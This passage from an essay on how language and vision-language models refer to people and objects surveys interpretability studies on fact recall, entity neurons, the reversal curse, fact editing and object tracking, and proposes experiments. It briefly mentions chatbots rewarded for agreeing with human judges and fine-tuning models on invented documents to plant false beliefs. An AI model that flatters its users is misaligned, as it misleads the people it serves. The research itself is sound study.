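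The shared slot seems well suited to *de re* reports because the model can keep track of the one cup in the text and switch between the colour Anna attributes to it and the colour it really has. For a *de dicto* report, the model also has to recognise that a description such as "the treasurer" belongs to the believer's point of view.

The linguist Gilles Fauconnier argued that the ambiguity between the two readings arises whenever a text describes something from two points of view, not just in reports of belief. An example is "In the portrait, the bald man has long hair". In their work on many mental spaces, Steele and colleagues found that a router trained on one kind of context, such as hypothetical situations, also largely controlled others, including beliefs, paintings and the past. Belief was no more separate than the rest, which they take as support for Fauconnier. But they acknowledge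 that their texts never contrasted the two readings or replaced one expression with another for the same thing, so this is only indirect evidence about *de re* and *de dicto* reports.

Researchers could test this directly with the case of Ana, who saw Ben pocket the takings but didn't know he was the treasurer. A model given the story should answer yes when asked whether Ana believes of the treasurer that he is stealing, but no when asked whether she would agree with the sentence "The treasurer is stealing". Researchers could then switch the router while the model processes "the treasurer". If the model's answer changed accordingly, the router would be helping to determine whose information identifies the person. If the router affected only which properties the model attributes to someone it has already identified, some other mechanism would have to separate the two readings.

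## Whether a model's use of a name follows the facts it has stored

When a user's message says that Petra is a dentist, a model can look the fact up there. If the user asks where Peano taught, the model has to produce the answer from its weights, the connection strengths it acquired in training. Researchers have learned a good deal about how a model gets from a name to a stored fact, but much less about what happens when the stored facts are false. Luke went on using "Peano" for Peano although the only thing he had read about him was true of Gödel. A model in the same position might also keep using the name for Peano, or it might start using it for Gödel.

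### From a name to a fact

In 2022 and 2023, Kevin Meng, Mor Geva and other researchers developed an account of how a model completes a prompt such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". Early attention layers combine the parts of the name at its last token. Feed-forward units, which process each token's vector separately, then add attributes such as Merkel's nationality, profession and language to the last token's vector, a step called enrichment. Finally, attention at the end of the prompt uses the words "mother tongue" to extract "German" from the enriched vector.

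A descriptivist might welcome this account, since the model seems to replace the name with a bundle of facts. Later work has complicated the account of the enrichment step. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on 2,000 prompts of this kind each. They copied the name's activation at one layer into all the later layers, so that those layers could add nothing to it. On average, the models could still answer correctly when the activation was copied from about layer 5 of 32 in Llama and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen.

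To test which earlier layers the model needed, the researchers then replaced Merkel's activations at those layers with ones from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German" and not "English", it didn't need the replaced layers. Most facts required several layers, but 33% of the routes in Llama and 79% in Qwen skipped at least one. For about four facts in five, a second set of layers could also produce the answer, though it is unclear whether the models ever use this second route without intervention. Hochman and colleagues conclude that it is "simplistic and misleading" to think of each fact as stored in particular feed-forward layers.

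They also checked whether the model forms a representation of the person before it retrieves the fact. They copied the name's activation into an unrelated prompt designed to make the model write out whatever name the activation encodes. This recovered the full name at some step in only 12.9% of Llama's main routes and 9.1% of Qwen's. So a model can usually retrieve a fact about Merkel without passing through a state from which this method can recover her name. The result doesn't rule out a representation of Merkel herself, because a state could represent her without encoding her name.

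### A neuron for Obama

Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, searched for such a representation among single neurons in the feed-forward layers. They gave models prompts such as "The origin of Barack Obama" and "The reputation of Barack Obama", and looked for a neuron that responded strongly to the name whatever the prompt asked about. If *z* is a neuron's activation, measured in standard deviations from its average on general text, its score was:

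score = (mean of *z*)² ÷ (standard deviation of *z* across the prompts)

A neuron with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2 scores 18, while one with the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.5 scores 72.

The researchers did this for 200 well-known people, places and other things. In Qwen2.5-7B, the model with the clearest results, 99% of the top-scoring neurons were in the first six of 28 layers. When the researchers multiplied the activation of Obama's neuron by −3, the model's score for recalling facts about him fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while its score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 had a similarly selective effect.

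Activating a person's neuron could also make the model answer questions about that person when the name was missing. The researchers replaced the name with "X", as in "Who is the spouse of X?", set the activation at "X" to an average over many names, and then activated the missing name's neuron, such as Obama's. They tested 109 questions that the model could answer when the name was present, and counted a success if one of the model's five most likely next tokens began a right answer. This worked 63.3% of the time with the right neuron, compared with 1.8% with another name's neuron and 1.8% with the average alone. The 63.3% is probably too high, because the researchers chose the intervention strength that worked best for each name. The effects were weaker and less consistent in models from other families.

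Most misspellings of "Barack Obama" activated the same neuron. Variants of "FBI" also shared a neuron, as did the name of Paris in several languages. This suggests that the Obama neuron works something like the label on a mental file, giving access to facts about Obama however the user writes his name. But the neuron may instead add a compressed description of him. Its early position in the model slightly favours the first reading, since Hochman and colleagues found that a fact usually becomes available only after several layers have processed the name, though they studied different models.

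In the published list of neurons, Helen of Troy and the city of Troy share a neuron, and so do Japan and the Empire of Japan. The researchers recorded activations at the last token of each name, so these neurons may be responding to the words "Troy" and "Japan". Suppressing the Troy neuron selectively impaired recall about the city, but the neuron failed the same test for Helen. A neuron that responds to both cannot by itself determine which of them the model is writing about, so later layers would have to separate them.

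### Signals that a name is familiar

A model also seems to represent whether it has anything stored under a name. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Do I Know This Entity?* using sparse autoencoders. These networks learn to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large set, and people can often tell what an individual direction responds to.

The researchers asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about the person or thing right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. In the models' internal activations, they found one direction that was active almost only for known names and another that was active almost only for unknown ones. The first was active for "Michael Jordan" and the film "12 Angry Men", and the second for "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

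Changing these signals changed what the model did. When the researchers strengthened the unknown-name direction in the 2-billion-parameter chat model, it refused to answer almost every question, even those about famous players. When they strengthened the known-name direction, the model invented facts in response to a question it had previously declined to answer, about a made-up player named Wilson Brown. The directions worked partly by changing attention. Strengthening the unknown-name direction made the attention heads that normally extract attributes pay less attention to the name.

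The signals do not pick out an individual independently of its attributes. The same known-name direction responds to Michael Jordan, a film and a Beatles song, so it can't be what distinguishes them. It is closer to an indicator of whether the model has stored anything about a name. The researchers' definition of a known name also depends on whether the model can recall attributes of the thing named.

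A name can refer to someone even when it triggers a model's unknown-name signal. People who know only that Feynman was some physicist still refer to him when they use his name, and a model that has stored no facts about an obscure player may still have learned his name from writers who knew who he was. The signal affects whether the model answers, but it doesn't determine whom the answer would be about.

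### When the description doesn't lead back to the name

Suppose a model has learned that Daphne Barrington is the director of the film *A Journey Through Time*. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found, in *The Reversal Curse*, that the description does not lead the model back to her name. One might expect it to if the model had stored the name as a description.

They invented celebrities and fine-tuned GPT-3 on 30 facts in which the name always came first and 30 in which the description always came first. They included 30 rewordings of each fact. They then asked new questions in both directions:

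| Order in training | Correct when the question keeps that order | Correct when the question reverses it |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50.0% is lower partly because reproducing a description word for word is harder than reproducing a name. Given the description of someone from the first group, the model was no more likely to produce the right name than a random one. Neither adding other facts in both orders nor using a larger model helped. But models could easily reverse a fact if it was in the prompt.

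GPT-4 showed a similar pattern with real people. In tests by Berglund and colleagues, it could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given those same parents, it could name the celebrity child only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name her son. This is less direct evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knows the order in which the training text gave these facts.

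The usual explanation is the direction of training. As *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains, a sentence of the form "A is B" trains a model to predict B after A, and nothing in it directly trains the model to predict A after B. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves a version of this for a simplified model. Facts in the trained direction occupy one block of a matrix of weights, and the reversed facts would need another block. Training in one direction leaves that second block at zero. The margin by which the right answer to a reversed question beats each wrong one is then:

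score(right answer) − score(wrong answer) = 0

So the model has no preference for the right name over the others, which is what Berglund and colleagues observed in GPT-3.

Different training methods help, as we would expect if this explanation is right. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on a reversed task for GLM, a model that learns by filling in gaps in text, and 0% for Llama. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) greatly improved performance on reversed questions by training models on each text twice, the second time with the word order reversed but names left intact. They argue that training on more ordinary text would not be enough, even with trillions of tokens, because most facts are rare and many will appear in only one order.

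These remedies may teach the model each direction separately rather than give it a single fact that it can use both ways. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared two of them on four sets of reversal problems. Both succeeded only when training explicitly required the model to predict the answer to the reversed question. Inside the models, the two directions appeared to be stored as separate entries. A model that passes the test may therefore have learned to go from Barrington to the film and, separately, from the film to Barrington.

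The papers from 2026 still treat the reversal curse as a problem for models that learn by predicting the next token. The figures for GPT-4 are from 2023, so it is less clear how often the curse affects the strongest current models. Reasoning before answering can also hide it. For instance, a model asked about Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son could list famous actors and recall the mother of each.

The reversal curse is good evidence that a name and a description are not interchangeable in a model's memory, but it is weaker evidence against descriptivism about reference. A person may be unable to recall the name of the actor who played the butler, yet on hearing it think at once, "the one who played the butler". Models that learned the name first can likewise get from the name to the description but not back. A descriptivist can still say that the name refers to whoever fits the description it brings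 up.

The models that learned the description first are harder for a descriptivist to explain. When asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, such a model answers "Uriah Hawthorne", but it can't say who Uriah Hawthorne is. Suppose Hawthorne were real. If the name referred only through the information it prompted the model to recall, the model's use of it would refer to nobody in any conversation that didn't mention the composition. On the causal theory, it would refer to Hawthorne in every conversation, just as people who have never heard of Le Verrier's description can refer to Neptune.

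### Making the stored facts false

Kripke had to imagine that Gödel didn't prove the incompleteness theorem, but researchers can give a model false information about a real person and see how it uses the name.

Fact editing means changing a model's weights or activations so that it gives a new answer to one question while its other answers stay the same. Yona and colleagues tried this by searching for a vector that, when added to the activation at Obama's name, made the model complete four sentences about his wife with a different name. The search penalised changes to six other facts, such as his birth in Hawaii and Joe Biden's role as his vice president. In the one case they describe, the model gave the new name for his wife and retained the other facts.

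We would naturally say that the edited model is wrong about Obama. The cluster version of descriptivism implies this too, since nearly everything else stored under the name still fits him. For the theories to imply different things, an editor would have to make most of the stored facts false of Obama and true of someone else.

Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that the best place to edit a fact in a model is often not where other methods locate the fact. Hochman and colleagues suggest that an edit can succeed by changing any step the model needs to reach the answer. A successful edit may therefore alter one answer without changing what the model has stored about the person.

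Researchers can change more by fine-tuning a model on many invented documents that treat a falsehood as true. *Believe It or Not* (2025) compares versions of such documents to find out what makes a model accept the falsehood. Keeping the documents consistent with each other and stating the claim clearly and directly both helped a lot. Making the documents more realistic mattered much less, and it seemed to matter little which people or institutions made the claim.

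This is compatible with Evans's view that the source of information determines what a name refers to. By "source", Evans meant what the information comes from, such as the mathematician whose proofs were in the urn, and not the person reporting it. A model could ignore the credentials of someone writing about Peano and still keep track of whom the text is about.

Experiments of this kind measure whether a model gives the false answer, how firmly it does so and what else changes. They don't show whom the model is using the name to refer to. Suppose researchers train a model to say that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. It will say so whether it has a false belief about Peano or has begun to use "Peano" as another name for Gödel. To tell which, researchers would have to see how the model uses the name after it learns who really found the proof.

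### Asking a model for its verdict

One could instead describe a Gödel-type case to a model and ask whom the name refers to. Machery et al. (2004) did this with people. In their version of the Gödel story, 58% of North American and 29% of Chinese participants said that a speaker who uses "Gödel" is talking about the man who took the credit. For a similar story about a Chinese astronomer, the figures were 55% and 32%.

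No published study seems to put such cases to language models. The nearest, Musker and Pavlick's *Testing Causal Models of Word Meaning in GPT-3 and -4* (2023), is about words for artefacts and adapts stories from an earlier experiment with people. In each story somebody makes an object for a purpose, and the reader judges whether a word such as "mop" applies to it. The stories vary what the maker intended, what the object is like and how people use it. GPT-4's judgements were much like people's, and they depended more on features such as the object's physical structure than on more remote ones such as its maker's intention. GPT-3's judgements did not match people's well, although the researchers tried several ways of presenting the stories.

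*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that this evidence consists entirely of GPT-4's answers to the stories. This limitation would be even greater with names, because models' training data includes *Naming and Necessity* and much of the literature on it. A model that answers that "Gödel" refers to Gödel may be repeating Kripke.

People's judgments about how names refer can also differ from how they use names. A philosopher who defends descriptivism in print, on hearing that Schmidt found the proof, will still say "So Gödel stole the proof!" rather than "So Gödel was called Schmidt!" The second remark would be the natural one if descriptivism were true of her own use of the name. A test of models should check whether their stated judgments about names differ from their use of names in the same way.

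### A test with an invented name

Researchers could base a test on Mandelkern and Linzen's story about Luke. They could choose two long-dead lighthouse keepers from an archive, keeper 12 and keeper 31, neither of whom appears in the model's training data. They would then give keeper 12 an invented name, "Tobin Marrack". Using real people ensures that the name refers to someone.

The researchers then write articles about keeper 12, Marrack, and fine-tune the model on them. The articles make only one claim about him, that he rescued the crew of the *Halcyon* in 1868, when in fact keeper 31 did. Because of the reversal curse, half of the articles should put the name first and half should put the description first. After fine-tuning, the only claim the model has stored about Marrack is true of keeper 31.

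Next, the researchers give the model an archive file with three entries:

- Keeper 12 worked in the north. The author of the articles about the rescue was writing about him and relied on his letters, in which he took the credit for it.
- Keeper 31 worked in the south and rescued the crew of the *Halcyon*.
- Keeper 47, whom the researchers have made up, worked in the west. His surname was Marrack, but he had no connection with the rescue or the articles.

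The model is asked to write a short museum label about the Tobin Marrack it has read about, saying where he worked. The task makes it use the name without discussing what names refer to. If it writes that Marrack worked in the north and took the credit for another man's rescue, it is using the name for keeper 12. If it writes that he worked in the south and never got the credit he deserved, it is using the name for keeper 31. The third entry is meant to detect a model that only matches the spelling.

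A second version would vary how much of the stored information is false. The researchers would train several copies of the model, each on a different set of articles about keeper 12. Each set would make ten claims about Marrack. In the first set, all ten would be true of keeper 12. In the second, nine would be true of him and one would be true only of keeper 31, and so on until all ten were true only of keeper 31. The archive file would show which claims fit which man.

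| If the model's use of "Marrack" follows | Museum label with one false claim | As more of the ten claims fit keeper 31 |
|---|---|---|
| the name's history | keeper 12 | it stays with keeper 12 |
| whoever fits most of the stored facts | keeper 31 | it switches to keeper 31 after the halfway point |
| a flexible profile, as Rhee proposes | may depend on the wording of the request | it moves gradually toward keeper 31 |
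| the spelling of the name | keeper 47 | it stays with keeper 47 |

The prediction for Rhee is the least certain of these because Rhee's profiles include both descriptions and habits of accepting corrections. A model with such habits might keep using the name for keeper 12 even when all ten claims are false of him.

The researchers should also ask fresh copies of the model whom "Marrack" refers to. If the copies mostly answered keeper 12 while the museum labels were about keeper 31, the model's answers about what names refer to would be a poor guide to how it uses them.

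The test couldn't distinguish Kripke's theory from causal descriptivism. A model that keeps using the name for keeper 12 might be relying on the history of the name, or on a description that also fits him, such as "the man those articles were about". To tell which, researchers would need to find and disable the part of the model that represents such a description, then see whether the model still used the name for keeper 12.

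If a model switched to keeper 31, that wouldn't refute the inheritance view either. Its defenders could say that "Marrack" still refers to keeper 12 and that the model is misusing it, just as Luke could use "Peano" for Gödel after mistaking a photograph. But the switch would raise a problem for Koch's argument, which assumes that a model can't give a name a new referent on its own. A model would be doing that if it regularly moved names to whoever fitted its stored facts.

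## Picking out objects in images and in action without describing them

Reference is easier to study when a system can see the object. An experimenter can move a cup, repaint it or swap it for an identical one, then check whether the system still picks out the original cup. Experimenters can't manipulate Peano in this way to find out what a model's word "Peano" is connected to. People can also say "that one" about a cup in front of them without knowing whose it is or even what it is. Philosophers call "this" or "that" a perceptual demonstrative when it refers to something the speaker perceives, and many think no description could replace it.

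### Visual indexes

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn believed that human vision has something that works like these words. In *Visual indexes, preconceptual objects, and situated vision* (2001), he points out that people often need to pick out one thing among many that look alike, and to keep track of it as it moves and changes. A description would be too complicated, or would soon stop fitting. Even to see that six dots lie in a line, the visual system must pick out those six dots while ignoring their colour and size.

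Pylyshyn proposed that people have four or five visual indexes, which link the visual system to objects without encoding their features or any other information about them. Like a finger resting on an object, an index lets a person go back to the object to find out its colour or to reach for it.

The best-known evidence comes from an experiment in Pylyshyn and Storm's *Tracking multiple independent targets* (1988). Seven students looked at a screen with ten identical plus signs. Between one and five of the signs flashed for ten seconds to mark them as targets. All ten then moved about at random, and the students had to follow the targets while keeping their eyes on the centre of the screen. When a solid square briefly replaced one of the signs, they pressed a key if that sign was a target. With five targets, they still got 85.6% right.

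By then the targets looked exactly like the other signs. Only their history set them apart, so the students must have kept track of them from the start.

People could have tracked the targets using descriptions. They would remember where each target was, move their attention quickly from one remembered place to the next, and assume that the plus sign nearest each place was the target. Pylyshyn and Storm calculated how accurate this strategy could be. In their second experiment, the signs' speeds and distances should have limited it to about 40%, but people scored 87%.

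Related experiments by Daniel Kahneman and colleagues suggest that the link is to an object, not a place. When people briefly saw a letter in a moving box, its effect on their later responses moved with the box instead of staying where the letter had appeared. The researchers called the visual system's temporary record of an object an "object file".

It is less certain that each target has its own index. The students were slower and made more mistakes when they had more targets, so tracking seems to draw on a limited resource. Later work found that people following more than three targets are better at telling them from the other objects than at saying which target is which, which is surprising if each has a separate index. Researchers have also built a model of the task that uses no indexes. But the experiments show that people can keep track of particular things even when no description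 of their appearance could distinguish them.

### Pointing by looking

In 1997, the computer scientist Dana Ballard and colleagues proposed that people also use their bodies as pointers. *Deictic Codes, Demonstratives, and Reference* (Raftopoulos and Müller, 2002) explains that on a timescale of about a third of a second, the shortest on which we can observe bodily movements, a person can refer to something just by turning their eyes to it. Someone pouring tea can look at the cup and pour there without needing a description of it. Ballard's group called this a deictic code, from the Greek word for pointing.

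Eyes can rest on only one spot at a time, but Pylyshyn's students followed several signs without moving their eyes. Gaze also selects a place rather than an object. If somebody swaps the cup for a bowl while the person pouring blinks, that person's gaze will be on the bowl, whereas an index is supposed to stay with the cup.

### Whether a perceptual link fixes reference

Coelho Mollo and Millière argued that a description can't refer unless its parts already do. Raftopoulos and Müller start from a similar point and conclude that some links between the mind and the world must come before concepts. They distinguish individuating an object (registering it as one thing that persists through time) from identifying it, for example as a house. Vision individuates an object first, by opening an object file based mainly on its location and motion, without using anything the person knows or believes.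 In their view, this causal process determines what "that" refers to.

Raftopoulos and Müller (2006), in *Nonconceptual Demonstrative Reference*, add that colour and shape can help vision pick out an object in a complicated scene without the viewer having to think of it as red or round. The object can then change colour and the viewer will still see it as the same object. Likewise, someone who takes an animal for a dog and then sees that it is a fox still sees it as the same animal.

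This is a good argument that people can refer to something before they know what it is. But it isn't clear that a causal link alone determines what "that" refers to. Light from a mug is also light from the near side of the mug, so a causal link to one is a causal link to the other. Ostertag raised the same difficulty about water and oxygen. Raftopoulos and Müller could answer that vision tracks whole mugs because it has built-in assumptions about how physical objects behave. But then the link depends partly on what the visual system is for, as the functional view would predict.

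Pylyshyn holds that a purely causal link makes misperception impossible, because to misperceive something is to take it for something it isn't. That would be a problem if, as Coelho Mollo and Millière think, reference requires the possibility of error. But an index can go wrong in another way, by switching from a target to a sign that passes close to it.

Crawford (2018), in *Perceptual Demonstrative Thought*, gives perceived properties a larger role. Suppose someone sees a raccoon in the garden and thinks "That raccoon is wounded." Philosophers disagree about whether the thought would have had the same content if an exactly similar raccoon had been there instead, or if the person had been hallucinating:

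| | If it had been an identical raccoon | If it had been a hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Gareth Evans and John McDowell | different content | no such thought |
| Tyler Burge | same content | same content |
| Crawford | same content | no such thought |

Crawford's reason is that people can see an animal's colour and shape, but can't see that it is this individual and not its double. The content of the thought depends on the properties they see. An identical raccoon would have the same properties, but in a hallucination there is no animal to have them.

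Crawford rejects the descriptivist claim that "that raccoon" means the same as a phrase such as "the raccoon I am now looking at", because young children can think about a raccoon they see without having any concept of seeing. Crawford also distinguishes the content of a thought from what it is about. Perceived properties determine the content, while a relation to the raccoon that is actually there determines which animal the thought is about.

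The same distinction applies to machines. Two identical raccoons on different nights could produce the same pixels in a camera. A network would then compute the same activations for both, and no probe or intervention could show which raccoon the activations were about on a given night.

### How a vision-language model finds an object

In most vision-language models, a vision encoder divides an image into small square patches and computes a vector for each. A language model then processes these vectors together with the tokens of the user's text.

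Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, studied how one such model, Qwen2-VL-7B, keeps track of which features belong to which object. They gave it images of coloured shapes, with captions that left out one shape. For example, an image might show a red square on the left and a blue circle on the right, with the caption "This is an image with a red square and a". The model should continue with "blue circle".

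At the last token of the caption, the model's activations in layers 19 and 20 mainly reflected where the missing object was. From about layer 23 on, the activations mainly reflected its colour and shape. The model seemed to compute a position first and then use it to fetch the features of whatever was there.

To test this, the researchers used a second image with the two objects swapped, so that the blue circle was on the left. They copied the output of individual attention heads at the last token from the second run into the first. The missing object was the blue circle in both runs, so copying a head that carried its features would make no difference. But copying a head that carried the position "left" should make the model name the red square, which was on the left of the first image. Heads in layers 18 to 21 did shift the model toward "red". In a similar experiment, the researchers found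 other heads, mostly in layers 21 to 27, that fetched the object's features.

They also swapped the position codes of objects in the image. The researchers measured how the key vectors that attention uses at one place, *A*, differ on average from those at another, *B*. If *D* is the average difference, they made these changes:

- new keys for the object at *A* = old keys + *D*
- new keys for the object at *B* = old keys − *D*

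Feng and Steinhardt had used this method on names and countries in text. After the change, the model gave the colour of the shape at *B* when asked for the colour of the shape at *A*. The change was 93% to 99% effective in layers 21 to 28, depending on the pair of places, and much less effective in earlier layers.

The model makes more mistakes when objects share features. In four-by-four grids with widely varied colours and shapes, it described the missing object correctly 79% of the time. When the sixteen objects were every combination of four colours and four shapes, this fell to 59%. The model's position codes were also weaker for these images. The researchers replaced its activation at layer 18 with the average activation for the same position in the more varied images. Accuracy rose to 70%, which suggests that weak position codes caused about half of the extra mistakes.

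Assouel and colleagues do not know what weakens the codes, but the cause may lie in an earlier step. To work out which object is missing, the model first finds the objects that the caption mentions, apparently by matching their features to the image. It is hard to locate a red square this way when the image has three other red shapes and three other squares. If this is right, the model first uses descriptions to find places, then uses those places to find features.

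### Where the position codes come from

Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, traced position codes to their source in five models. They trained probes to read an object's place in a row from the image vectors, before the language model had processed them, and the probes were almost perfect. Unexpectedly, the probes also worked on the empty background near each object. With three squares side by side, each square's position could be read from a whole strip of the image.

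Swapping the whole strips reliably changed which square the model took to be on the left, but swapping only the vectors for the left and right squares did not. When the researchers removed the position signal from the image vectors, the models did much worse. They still did better than chance because the language model can build a weaker position signal of its own.

They also strengthened the signal for ordinary photographs. This corrected 40% of a small Gemma model's mistakes about whether one object was left of, right of, above or below another, and 54.5% of a small Qwen model's. Adding random vectors instead corrected only 10% and 13%.

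Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, found that models also attach position codes to words. They put pictures of objects in each of sixteen places and asked questions such as "Is there a dog?" They then calculated a code for each place:

code for a place = average over all objects of (activation at the object's word when the object is in that place − average activation at that word over all sixteen places)

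The subtraction removes what is specific to dogs and leaves the effect of location. The resulting codes work for many different objects. In tests on 11 models, changing the code on an object's word to the one for the opposite side reversed about 64% of answers about left and right in the median model, compared with 29.5% for random vectors of the same size.

Kang and colleagues show, in a simplified mathematical model, how attention could copy a patch's position signal onto the word for the object in that patch. This would fit Cui and colleagues' findings, since the signal would start in the vision encoder and end up on the word. After that, the network relies much less on the image. Changing the image vectors had a strong effect in early layers but almost none after the middle of the network.

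### Representing things by their relation to an agent

In 1987, the computer scientists Philip Agre and David Chapman described a program, Pengi, that played a video game. It represented things by their relation to itself and to what it was doing. A household robot built this way could use one representation, the-cup-that-I-am-holding, instead of a separate name for every cup. Whatever it learned about handling one cup would then apply to the next cup it picked up.

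Pylyshyn's visual index is supposed to stay with one object, while the-cup-that-I-am-holding stands for whichever cup is in the robot's hand. This is useful because the same representation works for any cup the robot holds. In this respect it is more like a description than a name, although it describes the cup only by its relation to the robot.

Finney, Gardiol and Oates (2002), in *The Thing That We Tried Didn't Work Very Well*, tested whether such representations help an agent to learn. In a simulated world of coloured blocks, their agent had to remove any blocks on top of a green block and then pick up the green one.

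In one version, every block had an arbitrary name, and the agent could perceive each block's colour and location and what was under it. In two other versions, the agent had a movable focus of attention and a marker that it could leave on a block. In one of these it perceived only the block in focus, and in the other it also perceived the marked block.

The researchers expected the agents with a focus to learn faster because they had far fewer possible observations. These agents could receive 512 or 4,096 different observations, regardless of the number of blocks, while the agent with names could receive about 3 trillion in the larger of two block worlds. But the agents with a focus learned more slowly than the agent with names, and adding a block made them do even worse.

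One reason was that a learning agent has to try random actions, and some of these moved the focus to a different block. The same command, "pick up", then had a completely different result. When the researchers changed this command so that it always took the top block of the stack in focus, and removed the commands for moving the marker, the agents with a focus learned about as fast as the agent with names.

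These agents also couldn't always tell which situation they were in. Suppose an agent is looking at a red block. If it has just looked up from the green block, it knows that the red one is on top of the green one and in the way. But if it shifted its gaze from the table to something red, it can't tell whether the red block is on the green one. Remembering more of its past observations would not always help.

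These were small networks and decision trees, so the result is weak evidence about how well a modern agent would learn. But the problem applies to any system that refers to things only through its current focus. Once the focus moves, the system needs another way to find the same object again, such as a name, a remembered feature or a marker that stays where it was put.

### Robots trained on vision and action

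The language model in SayCan, the robot discussed earlier, was not retrained on the robot's successes and failures. Many robots of 2025 and 2026 instead use a vision-language-action model, a single system that takes in camera images and an instruction and produces movements. Google DeepMind introduced one such model, Gemini Robotics, in 2025. Developers train these models largely on recordings of robots carrying out tasks, often with a person controlling them.

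On the functional view, training a model on recordings of a person steering a robot could connect its internal states to objects more closely than training on captions does. If the person steered the robot's hand toward a mug in thousands of recordings, a state that tracks the mug's location will help the model reproduce those movements, so training will tend to preserve that state.

But training on recordings rewards a model for moving as the person did, even when the person missed the mug. Similarly, human judges reward a chatbot for agreeing with them. The problem is smaller if developers also reward the robot for lifting the mug, because that reward depends on the mug rather than anyone's opinion.

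### Whether the link is live

One way to compare these systems with a person looking at something is to test whether they have a live link to the object, so that a change in the object now can change the system's state. Cojocariu found that language models lack this coupling.

A person watching a mug has a continuing link to it, and so does a robot with its camera on the mug. If someone slides the mug to the left, the robot's next image is different and the robot can adjust its movement. A vision-language model that receives a photograph of the mug has no such link. Its answer can still be about that particular mug, because the mug helped produce the photograph, but the mug could break a minute later without affecting the model.

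A model that fails this test may still refer to things directly, just as a historian can refer directly to Aristotle without a live link to him. But the model can't check whether it has the right mug by looking again from another angle or picking it up.

### Following an object through change

A second test is whether a system can follow an object when appearance doesn't distinguish it from others. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (Liu and Lee, 2026) used videos in which a ball goes under one of three identical cups, or a card is turned face down among others, and someone then shuffles them. After five swaps, Gemini 3 Pro found the right cup or card 34% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The other leading models of early 2026 did no better. Most could find the ball when nothing moved, but their accuracy dropped sharply after even one swap.

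Some models had seemed good at this. In an earlier set of real videos, Gemini 3 Pro was right 80% of the time. But some of the cups in those videos were transparent or looked different from one another, so a model could find the right one by its appearance. On the videos with three identical, opaque cups that moved, Gemini 3 Pro was right 31% of the time.

Liu and Lee also offer a mathematical explanation. They prove that following five or more identical objects through a video of any length belongs to a certain class of problems. If a widely held conjecture is true, a transformer can't solve these problems in a single pass and has to write down intermediate steps. When every object looks different, the task is much easier because the model only has to search for the one that matches.

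They then trained a model called Molmo2 to write out the target's path before answering, and it scored over 90% on their artificial videos. However, *Ask About the Right Moment* (2026) reports that the same model performs only at chance on real videos of the cup game. It proposes having a vision-language model identify the cup at a moment when the ball is visible, then having a separate program follow that cup from frame to frame. Both are needed because the vision-language model can't follow the cup and the program can't determine which cup a question is about. Similarly, people needed a description of Neptune only once, when they named it.

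The shell game tests whether a system can follow an object without help from its features. A harder test would make those features misleading. Suppose someone paints a white cup blue while a second white cup stands beside it, then moves both. A system that looks for the white cup will switch to the second one, but a person who has been watching will not. The cups have to move because otherwise a system could pass using only a position code. Both tests would be worth trying on the stronger models released since early 2026.

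### Staying on target when the description is wrong

The third test resembles Kripke's story about Gödel. Suppose a system is following a fox that it has described as a dog, and then a real dog walks into view. If the description determines what the system is following, the system should switch to the dog. A person would stay with the fox and correct the description.

Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, found some evidence that models depend on the description. They asked three models to draw a box around an object of a given kind. Their ability to do this depended on attention heads that were crucial for recognising what was in the image, so identification seemed to come before location. In Pylyshyn's theory, by contrast, vision picks out an object before recognising it.

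The comparison isn't quite fair, because a person asked to draw a box around the dog also has to recognise the dog first. Pylyshyn's claim is about what happens after someone notices an animal, whatever it turns out to be.

Another of their experiments shows that a model can locate an object fairly independently of its appearance. The researchers copied some of the object's image vectors at random into the area around it, and the models drew larger boxes to match. When the researchers shuffled the vectors within the object, two LLaVA models located it almost as well as before, but the accuracy of a third model, InternVL, fell from 73% to 38%.

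A better test would give the system both a target and a misleading description. *DISTRACT* (2026) does this with five programs that follow a target through a video with the help of a phrase, such as "the player in white moving toward the basket". A program may follow the right player without using the phrase, so success with an accurate phrase doesn't show what the phrase contributes. The study therefore varies the phrase while making the video progressively harder to see.

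If a program switches to another player who fits the phrase, the description has determined its target. If it stays with the original player, the result is harder to interpret, because the program may have a link to the player that overrides the description, or the phrase may never have reached the part of the network that does the tracking. According to the study, only looking inside the program could show which explanation is correct.

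Researchers could run the test on a robot during a task. They might point to a mug of coffee, with a mug of tea nearby, and ask the robot to pick up "the mug with tea in it." Reaching for the tea would not show that the robot can't refer to things directly, because it may have followed the words rather than the gesture. Its response would be more informative if it picked up the coffee and then noticed the mistake. If it could report that the mug in its hand is the one it took to contain tea, it would have kept track of one mug while its description of that mug changed.

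### Whether a position code is a description by place

Vision-language models often find an object through its position, so it matters whether a position code is really a description such as "the thing on the left". Pepp's test is to suppose that the object doesn't meet the condition. Experiments on Qwen2-VL came close to this test. When researchers copied the code for "left" from an image with the blue circle on the left, the model picked out the red square, because that was on the left of the image it was processing. The code led to whatever was in that place, whereas an index for the blue circle should have led to the blue circle.

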